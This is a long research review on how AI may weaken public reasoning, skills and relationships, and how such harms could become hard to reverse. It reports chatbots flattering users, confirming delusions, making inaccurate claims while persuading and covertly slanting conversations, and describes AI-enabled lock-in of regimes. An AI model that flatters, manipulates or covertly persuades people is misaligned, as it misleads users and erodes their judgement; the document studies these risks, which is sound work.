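People who want to check a government or a company have to find out what it is doing, argue about it and agree on enough to act. AI could interfere with this in four ways. Lasting harm to a society takes more than one person's false belief, so each has its own conditions:

- Persuasion at scale: chatbots argue for a cause with millions of people. They would have to reach people whom nobody pays to listen, and the new opinions would have to last or be renewed. One side would also need much better access than its opponents, or their efforts would largely cancel out.
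- Cheap false content: AI produces fake articles, images and people at almost no cost. Many people would have to believe the fakes, or stop believing genuine evidence, and corrections would have to keep failing.
- A narrow channel: people learn about the world through a few models. The models would have to share a slant or an error that users rarely check and that no rival or auditor exposes.
- Sameness: people who use the same models write and think more alike. The loss of variety would have to spread from their texts to their ideas and persist when they work without AI.

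### How persuasive chatbots are

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of the recent persuasion experiments, described in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They asked 76,977 UK adults to rate their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100. People in the treatment group then discussed a statement with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

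Chats moved opinions an average of 9.4 points towards the position the model argued for. A model with the most persuasive combination of settings would move them an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who were initially opposed.

Models were most persuasive when told to use facts and evidence, which shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to persuade. Giving models information about the user added less than half a point, and ten times as much training compute added about 1.6 points. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, at least matching a much larger commercial model, so no side could easily keep this ability to itself.

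Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear gain from tailoring messages to the reader or making them interactive. In the larger British experiments, however, a conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word text.

An AI fact-checker, whose ratings largely agreed with those of professionals, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but the more persuasive settings tended to be less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the instructions asked for information, compared with 78% when they didn't. In the most persuasive combinations of settings, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making more claims.

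*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no relation between the share of a conversation partner's claims that were false and whether people thought that partner had made things up.

The 2026 experiments compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who chose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

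Most of the effect fades:

| Persuader | Participants | Comparison group | Straight after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, 2025 | 76,977 people | No persuasive chat | 9.4 points | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect left after a month |
| AI, 2026 | Part of a follow-up with 2,782 people | Neutral chat | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
| Humans, 2026 | Part of the same follow-up | Neutral chat | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, indistinguishable from zero |

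If people kept 40% of the shift each month, a 12.9-point shift would shrink to about a thousandth of a point in ten months (12.9 × 0.4¹⁰). But 1.9 points remained, which suggests that people lose most of the shift within weeks but keep a small part for much longer. The comparison is rough because the two follow-ups involved different models and participants.

Opinions about well-known candidates are harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that backed either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2–3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, the effect was more than 10 points.

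Chatbots can also persuade people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions. This raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a neutral chat. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. The instructions to the models that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures, so experiments on opinions may be a poor guide to behaviour.

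### Why a paid conversation overstates a campaign

People in a paid experiment have agreed to talk to the chatbot, but a campaign has to find its own audience. Roughly,

average shift = share of voters reached × shift among them × share of the shift left on election day.

If 2% of voters talk to a campaign's chatbot, the chatbot shifts those voters by 10 points, and 40% of that shift lasts, then the average shift across all voters is 0.02 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.08 points. The effect could be smaller because voters also hear from the other side and can close the chat.

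In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared ordinary chatbot use with a paid conversation. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly gave some users a version that covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The rest kept the unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

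Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, covert persuasion would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation would shift it by about 21 points.

The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. Assignment to the covert version raised the chance of seeing the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect of assignment, 0.034 standard deviations, by 0.51 gives an estimated effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on people who saw the argument because of their assignment, a fifth of the open conversation's effect.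 A passing mention is a weak argument, and the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in an open one.

Repetition might have made up for weak arguments, but weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect over eight weeks. That is too short a period to rule out a build-up over years.

A real company might be less persuasive than this, because Velez and colleagues paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week and chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views. It might also be more persuasive, because it could train the model itself to persuade, while the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions.

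### Whether a model's slant moves its users

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A subtler slant would be harder to notice, and it would probably matter most when users raise the subject themselves. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot. A version that presented social media favourably moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced version, and the effect was 0.10 three weeks later.

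Most people seldom ask chatbots about elections. In one week of September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude, and requests for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. Politics, public policy and social issues together came up in about 5.75%, so a company that slanted answers across many subjects would have more chances to influence users, though auditors would also have more chances to detect the slant.

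Users may leave a slanted chatbot. Those with the covertly slanted version rated it as more biased than other users rated theirs, and they were less willing to keep using it. This protection depends on users having an alternative, so it is weaker in China, where all domestic chatbots censor their answers.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every political campaign had equal access to AI, the companies supplying it could give some campaigns an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

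### False content and invented people in elections

Experts expected the 2024 US presidential election to be the "first AI election", according to The Fulcrum (*AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats*, 2026). By early October 2026, Franz and Ridout had counted almost 170 AI-generated political ads in that year's midterm campaigns (*We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, 2026). Many did not disclose the use of AI, because the rules differ from state to state. Two weeks later, Truthout's Walker put the spending above $137 million (*More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*, 2026). Most of the ads came from Republican campaigns and showed Democratic opponents in invented scenes. No federal rules covered them, according to Dale Leal (*Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, 2026).

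After the vote, Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that the ads had failed. Republicans lost heavily, and the Democrat James Talarico won the Senate race in Texas though he was among the candidates most often shown in deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). But the election result is weak evidence that the ads failed, because nobody knows how the vote would have gone without them, and Talarico might have won by more.

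People can also use AI to invent the reporters behind false stories. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI reported stopping in October 2026. Its operatives used ChatGPT to create seven fake reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Legitimate outlets published some of the material, which shows that the fakes could get past editors but does not show that they changed readers' minds.

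Chatbots offer only partial protection against deception. In tests that Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center ran in 2026, popular chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

Some researchers doubt that making false content easier to produce changes much. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that demand limits how much of it people consume. The internet already holds far more false content than anyone could read, most people see little of it, and the minority who want it can easily find it. This argument applies best to material people choose, such as partisan websites, and less well to fakes that reach readers through a source they already trust, as the Iranian stories did, or to errors in a chatbot's answer to an ordinary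 question.

### Better writing, less variety

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more original and better written on average, and less creative writers gained the most. But these stories were also more alike than those people wrote alone. Each writer benefits from a good idea even if others receive a similar one, so writers have little reason to give up the tool.

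The loss of variety may depend on how developers train the model. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) found that essays became more alike when people wrote with a model trained to follow instructions, but not when they used a model without that training.

Both experiments measured texts that people wrote while they had access to AI. Neither tested whether the writers' own ideas or opinions became more alike afterwards, as a lasting social harm would require.

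### Correcting beliefs and finding common ground

Persuasive chatbots can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had people discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials of such dialogues, in which the average reduction was 0.45 standard deviations. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,290 people that removed features of the dialogue one at a time. The facts the chatbot supplied accounted for most of the effect.

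*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) shows that chatbots can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. Participants rated a chatbot's arguments as stronger when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it debunked one. Their trust in AI rose in both cases, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale when the chatbot promoted the theory and by 0.37 when it debunked it. People's trust in a chatbot is therefore a poor sign that it has told them the truth.

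AI can also help groups that disagree find common ground. In the Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, people write their opinions and one language model drafts statements that the group might accept. A second model predicts how strongly participants would endorse each draft. The participants criticise the chosen statement, and the system revises it.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators. The margin is modest, and the larger gain may be that software can serve far more groups than human mediators can. Groups were also less divided after AI mediation, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026). The AI's first statements weighted minority views in proportion to the size of the minority, and its revised statements tended to give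 those views more weight.

Critics object to making agreement the goal of AI mediation, since a debate can be worthwhile even if the participants never agree. AI saves the mediator's time, but *Habermolt* (2026) notes that participants must still read, write and return as the discussion develops. Mediation therefore competes for the same scarce attention that limits political persuasion.

### Effects on public trust

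Experts told Axios they worry that voters may start to doubt genuine evidence as well as fakes (Walker, 2026, *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*). *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (Vaccari and Chadwick, 2020) provides some experimental support. In the study, about 2,000 people in the UK watched versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. It left more people uncertain than misled, and those who were uncertain had less trust in news on social media. The researchers measured trust straight after the video, so the result does not show whether the loss lasts.

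Politicians can exploit such doubt by calling a true story fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested this tactic on American adults. The tactic won back some support when the scandal appeared in a written report, but generally not when there was video. Better deepfakes could make it more effective against video by giving people more reason to doubt real footage.

Evidence on lasting effects is scarce. Long-running opinion surveys are of limited help because Americans' trust in government and the news media had been falling for decades before chatbots appeared, so a further fall would not by itself show that AI was the cause.

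## How AI affects skills, judgement and relationships

Even people with reliable information need the skill to check it, the judgement to act on it and other people to act with. AI could weaken people's skills, judgement and relationships simply by being convenient, even if it doesn't deceive anyone.

### Handing over a task, losing a skill and never learning it

An accountant who lets software add up a column can still do the sum herself, only more slowly, if the software fails. But a pilot who relies on autopilot for years may lose the skill of flying by hand, which is called deskilling. A trainee who has always had autopilot may never acquire the skill at all. Without it, neither can safely take over if the autopilot fails, and they may also miss its mistakes while it is working.

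Losing a skill isn't always harmful. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. Losing a skill matters to a society if the tool that replaces it can fail, the skill is important and too few people still have it.

Over decades, newcomers failing to learn skills may matter more than experts forgetting them. Suppose careers in a profession last 30 years, equal numbers of people retire each year, and newcomers stop learning a skill. After 10 years a third of the profession lacks it, and after 30 years everyone does, even though nobody forgot it. By then nobody in the profession can teach it. Societies have adapted to earlier technologies mainly by educating the next generation for new work, as Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, but that remedy depends on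 people still being able to learn.

### Doctors who lose access to AI

In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen during colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The clinics switched the AI on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

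Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. After they had started using AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without it. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, so they had already learned the skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be a lapse of attention, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

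The comparison was not randomised, and the patients also changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more people from their waiting lists and performed almost twice as many colonoscopies. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review, adds that the number of advanced growths found did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

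Another figure in the study makes it less certain that deskilling caused the decline. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still below the 28.4% they had found without it in the earlier period. If later patients had fewer adenomas, detection rates would be lower both with and without the AI. Deskilling could produce the same pattern if the AI made up for only part of the lost skill.

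A Norwegian trial did not find deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. The share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres was:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
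|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's result after AI differed significantly from its result before. This trial was not randomised either, since every doctor went through the phases in the same order. It also can't rule out a moderate loss, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

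AI may help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

### Students who practise with AI

Evidence about learning is stronger because researchers can randomly decide who gets AI. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran such an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. They randomly assigned whole classes to practise mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a tutor version of it, or with only their books and notes. The tutor had the correct solutions and gave hints instead of answers. Students then took an exam without any help.

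The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, from about 32% of the available marks to 27%. The tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores almost unchanged. Good practice results were therefore a poor guide to what students had learned. Students who used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who used the tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

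Bastani and colleagues concluded that the ordinary chatbot had harmed students mainly because they used it as a "crutch", rather than because its mistakes misled them. It solved the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time, but the researchers found little sign that students did worse on exam questions where the chatbot had made more errors on the matching practice problem.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer set of randomised experiments, which tested 1,222 adults on fractions and reading. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay with or without AI. Fan summarises two more experiments, one by Shen and Tamkin on software engineers learning a new code library and one by Barcaui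 on students.

| Experiment | Time of unaided test | Result for people who had used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | Same session | 17% lower |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Within minutes | Solved 71% of problems, against 77% without AI |
| Shen and Tamkin | After the task | 17% lower |
| Contractor and Reyes | Same session and a week later | 0.27 standard deviations higher at first, with a smaller gain after a week |
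| Barcaui | 45 days later | 11 percentage points lower |

How people use AI may explain much of the difference. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. They solved 65% of the test problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints. Contractor and Reyes found that students who used AI as a tutor kept their gains, while those who had it write for them did not. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated and would have done well anyway. The Turkish experiment avoids this problem because the researchers chose which classes got hints.

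Liu and colleagues also measured persistence by counting how often people skipped a problem. In their first experiment, people who had just lost access to AI skipped 20% of problems, compared with 11% for the others. However, that experiment had probably kept more weak participants in the AI group, because they could pass an early check with the AI's help. When the researchers corrected this in the second experiment, the rates were 10% and 7%, and the difference could be due to chance. Participants were not paid for correct answers, so some may have skipped problems they would have tried to solve at work or in an exam.

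Fan describes observational data from 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised tests but fell on supervised ones.

According to PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores*, the county-wide exam scores of pupils in China who took up AI fell by about 23%, or 1.3 standard deviations. That is a very large drop for a single change in how pupils study. The estimated drop in high school and university entrance exam scores was about 7%. Pupils may have turned to AI when they were already losing interest in school, which would make AI's effect look larger than it was.

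Developers can reduce the harm by changing the tool. The Turkish tutor used the same model as the ordinary chatbot, with different instructions. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that giving people feedback on their own use of AI made them rely on it less. But students who want the answer can still get it from another chatbot.

### Flattering advice

Chatbots tend to agree with their users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models personal disputes from Reddit in which the forum's members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

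The researchers then ran three randomised experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either supported them or said they were at fault. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical chatbot. People who received flattery were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and by 10% in the real ones. They were also more convinced they were right. Telling people the reply came from an AI rather than a person did not weaken the effect.

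One possible reason is that the flattering replies mentioned the other person less often, as Cheng and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the study. Participants still rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use that model again. A company that trains its models to earn good ratings may therefore make them more flattering.

These experiments compared flattering advice with critical advice and did not include a group that received no advice. Part of the difference may come from critical replies persuading people to apologise, so the percentages may overstate the damage flattery does. The researchers also asked people about their intentions right after the advice, and did not check whether they later made up with the other person. Friends also flatter, but a chatbot is available at any hour and never has to deal with the other person in the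 dispute.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for similar problems outside the laboratory. Their study, from Anthropic and two other institutions, covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person holds false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really their own or acts against their own values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the study mainly measures the potential for each of these:

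- Distorted beliefs: the AI confirms a delusion, for example that the government is plotting against the user.
- Distorted value judgements: the user relies on the AI to decide who is right or whether someone is a good person.
- Distorted actions: the user lets the AI make personal decisions, or sends messages it has written word for word.

A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each problem. It also looked for conditions that might make harm more likely, such as a personal crisis or a strong attachment to the AI. In a check, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings.

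The most common severe problem was the potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe problems of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software. In 0.048% of all conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, users had done something that seemed to conflict with their values, such as sending a message drafted by the AI and then regretting it. Both figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

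In another set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average when users had acted against their values, probably because many of them already regretted it.

The share of rated conversations with these problems rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether it rose because the models had changed, because users had become more open about their troubles, or because different people had started leaving ratings.

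### From a low rate to a large number

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the scale with a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day:

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

That is about 28 million conversations a year. The number of people is smaller because some users have many such conversations. If each person had 100 a year, for example, the total would be about 280,000 people.

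False alarms could also inflate the count, because severe cases are rare. If the model wrongly rated just 0.03% of all conversations as severe, 30,000 of the 76,000 would be false alarms. The calculation also assumes that users of other chatbots resemble Claude's, and some of the people it counts would have held the same false beliefs without AI.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people.

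### Loneliness and companion apps

It is harder to establish whether such attachment leaves people lonelier. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), a study by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

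People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end of the trial. Voice seemed to help at first compared with text, but the advantage faded among heavy users. The researchers did not randomise how much people used the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the other way round. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one makes people lonelier than not using one.

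In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people spent ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. On average, Replika had no significant effect on their social lives. People who longed more for company tended to see the chatbot as more human, and people who saw it as more human reported that it affected their relationships more. However, ten minutes a day is a short time, and people who seek out a companion app may react differently from people whom researchers ask to try one.

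Companion apps can also help. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) found that talking to one relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and that the relief recurred over a week of use. The apps could still do harm in the long run if people who feel better after a chat make less effort to see friends. AI can also teach social skills. Fan describes a randomised trial of 968 people in which those who practised empathetic conversation with feedback from AI improved by almost a standard deviation on most measures.

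Much of the evidence on young people comes from surveys. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) found that about a third of American teenagers had discussed something serious with an AI companion instead of a person. But most teenagers who used companions still spent more time with their friends than with the companions. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024), 3% of 1,006 students who used Replika said it had stopped them thinking about suicide. Other reports have linked flattering chatbots to self-harm and suicide. Neither kind of report shows how often chatbots prevent or cause such crises.

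### Weeks of evidence about decades of change

No study yet shows that AI has made a whole population less skilled, worse at judging conflicts or lonelier. Most of the randomised experiments last minutes to weeks. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) warns that the experiments on learning do not by themselves show a lasting loss of skill, and Fan concludes that they support no claim about whole populations. Small effects could build up over years of use, or fade as schools change their teaching and people learn when not to use AI.

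Pocket calculators raised similar fears in the 1970s. *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (Hembree and Dessart, 1986) combined 79 studies and found that most pupils who used calculators kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was fourth grade, where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back average pupils, who were still learning basic arithmetic.

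This history is a reason to doubt predictions of general decline, but calculators do only a narrow part of mathematics, and schools could keep testing pupils without them. Chatbots can take over much more. Fan cites an analysis of 574,740 student conversations with Claude, in which students most often handed over the work of creating something new (39.8%), followed by analysis (30.2%).

Researchers have found it harder to settle how social life online affects people. *Internet Paradox* (Kraut et al., 1998) followed 169 people through their first year or two online and found that those who used the internet more became lonelier and more depressed. *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002), a follow-up of the same group, found that most of these effects had disappeared.

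Better evidence on social media came much later. Allcott and colleagues, in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), paid randomly chosen people to leave Facebook for four weeks. Their well-being improved by only about 0.09 standard deviations, and they knew less about the news. But leaving Facebook while most of a person's friends stay on it is not the same as living before it existed.

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin came closer to that comparison in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022). Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, so they could compare students who already had it with those who did not. They found that its arrival worsened mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. The study appeared some 16 years after the events it examined. ChatGPT opened to the public in many countries at once, so a similar study of AI would have to compare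 schools or employers that adopted it at different times.

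## When these harms become hard to reverse

Most bad arrangements end eventually because a leader dies, allies desert, workers strike, crowds revolt, a foreign rival invades, people's values change, or somebody offers a better alternative. If each of these seven events independently had a 2% chance of ending a harm in any given year, the harm would have a 13% yearly chance of ending (1 − 0.98⁷) and would last between seven and eight years on average. If AI ruled out five of the seven, the yearly chance would fall to 4% and the average duration would rise to 25 years. A harm can therefore last for decades even when some ways of ending it remain, though it becomes permanent only when none do.

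### Leaders and allies

Francisco Franco ruled Spain until his death in 1975, and the king he had chosen as his successor then helped dismantle the dictatorship. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how AI could prevent such a change. Institutions can survive for centuries partly because people can copy their constitutions or scriptures unchanged, but each generation interprets the text for itself. A regime that ran on AI could also copy the interpreter, by saving a version of a model that shared its values and repeatedly replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies.

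A later leader who controlled the system could still retrain it. To stop that, a ruler would need commitment technology, meaning tools that make a promise very hard to break. For example, two states might build a treaty into their automated armies in a way that each could verify. This could help rivals who distrust each other make peace, but the treaty might stay in force after both sides came to regret it.

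Loyal AI workforces would let a ruler depend on fewer allies, and AI surveillance and lie detection could expose any who planned to defect. Lie detection is still being tested, and an unreliable detector would flag loyal officials too, which might give them a reason to rebel. A democracy could also use these tools to catch officers plotting a coup.

### Strikes, revolts and foreign rivals

A general strike does less damage when machines can keep producing without workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds that people would lose influence as customers. Household spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, so a boycott that withdrew a tenth of it would remove about 7% of all demand. If AI businesses did most of the buying and households' share fell to 20%, the same boycott would remove 2%.

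Revolts often succeed because soldiers refuse to fire on the crowd, and an automated force might never refuse. Surveillance could also help a government arrest the organisers early. So far it has not reliably prevented mass protest, as the protests in China in 2022 and Iran in 2026 show. But Iran's government survived because it found enough people willing to kill protesters, and a government with an automated force would not need them.

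Foreign rivals have ended some of the worst regimes. Vietnam's invasion, for example, drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia in 1979. Rivals could lose this ability if one country pulled far enough ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with two economies on the same accelerating path, of size e^(t²) at time t, one of them a single period ahead of the other. The leader's economy is then

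e^((t+1)²) / e^(t²) = e^(2t+1)

times as large as the follower's. The ratio is 2.7 at the start, 20 after one period and 148 after two. If both economies grew at the same steady rate instead, it would stay at 2.7. The example assumes that the follower cannot catch up by copying, yet open-weight models have so far trailed the best closed ones by only months.

A world government could arise from such dominance, or from an agreement between major powers to control dangerous technology. Either way, it would have no outside competitors, so a bad constitution could last an extremely long time.

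### Changing values

Attitudes often change because a new generation disagrees with its parents. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility that advances in neuroscience or brain-computer interfaces will let people lock in their own beliefs, or their children's, so firmly that they never reconsider them. That technology does not exist. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism that requires less new technology. A movement that ruined its own followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading its ideas without healthy or even willing human followers.

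AI could also speed up changes in values. *Position* (2026) draws on research in which institutions and values reinforce each other. For example, people living under corrupt institutions learn to expect corruption, which makes them tolerate those institutions. AI that taught different expectations could weaken this cycle, while AI that repeated the existing ones would strengthen it.

### Technical dependence

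A better alternative helps only if people can switch to it. According to *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), removing AI becomes highly disruptive once an institution has built it into administration, finance or critical infrastructure. Staff then find it easier to modify the system than to redesign the work without it. *Expert Assessment* (2025) adds that AI depends on expensive, long-lived infrastructure, which its owners are reluctant to abandon. AI can also prolong an older arrangement by making it more efficient, for example by cutting costs in a polluting industry that would otherwise have lost its customers.

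Suppose a tax office could save £2 million a year by leaving its AI supplier, and leaving would cost £6 million. It would recover that cost in three years. If it stayed and connected its payroll, fraud checks and correspondence to the supplier's system, leaving might cost £30 million. Recovering that at £2 million a year would take 15 years, which is longer than most officials plan ahead.

A change can be hard to reverse when it removes what the alternative needs to work. *Agentic AI* (2026) gives two examples from earlier technology. When Google redesigned how extensions work in its Chrome browser, volunteers still had their lists of content to block, but Chrome could no longer run them in full. Public blocklists of spammers lost much of their use when large email providers began using private data from all their customers to filter messages.

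Replacing AI with people could be much harder than replacing one chatbot with another, which most customers can still do quickly. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for jobs they think AI will take, and employers to stop paying for that training. Fewer people can then do the work, so employers need AI even more.

Even strong technical dependence can end quickly if everyone switches at the same time. Railways in the American South used a wider gauge than most of the country until 1886. After months of preparation, they converted more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days.

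### How feedback multiplies a harm

The training example is a feedback loop, in which a harm causes more of itself. Suppose a shock does d units of harm, and each round of harm produces g times as much in the next. If g lies between 0 and 1, the total is

d + gd + g²d + … = d/(1 − g).

| g | Total harm | Share of it done in the first ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2d | 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 5d | 89% |
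| 0.9 | 10d | 65% |
| 1 or more | No limit until something saturates | – |

Saturation might mean, for example, that AI has already taken every job it can do. The last column shows that stronger feedback also delays more of the eventual harm. At 0.9, a third of it is still to come after ten rounds.

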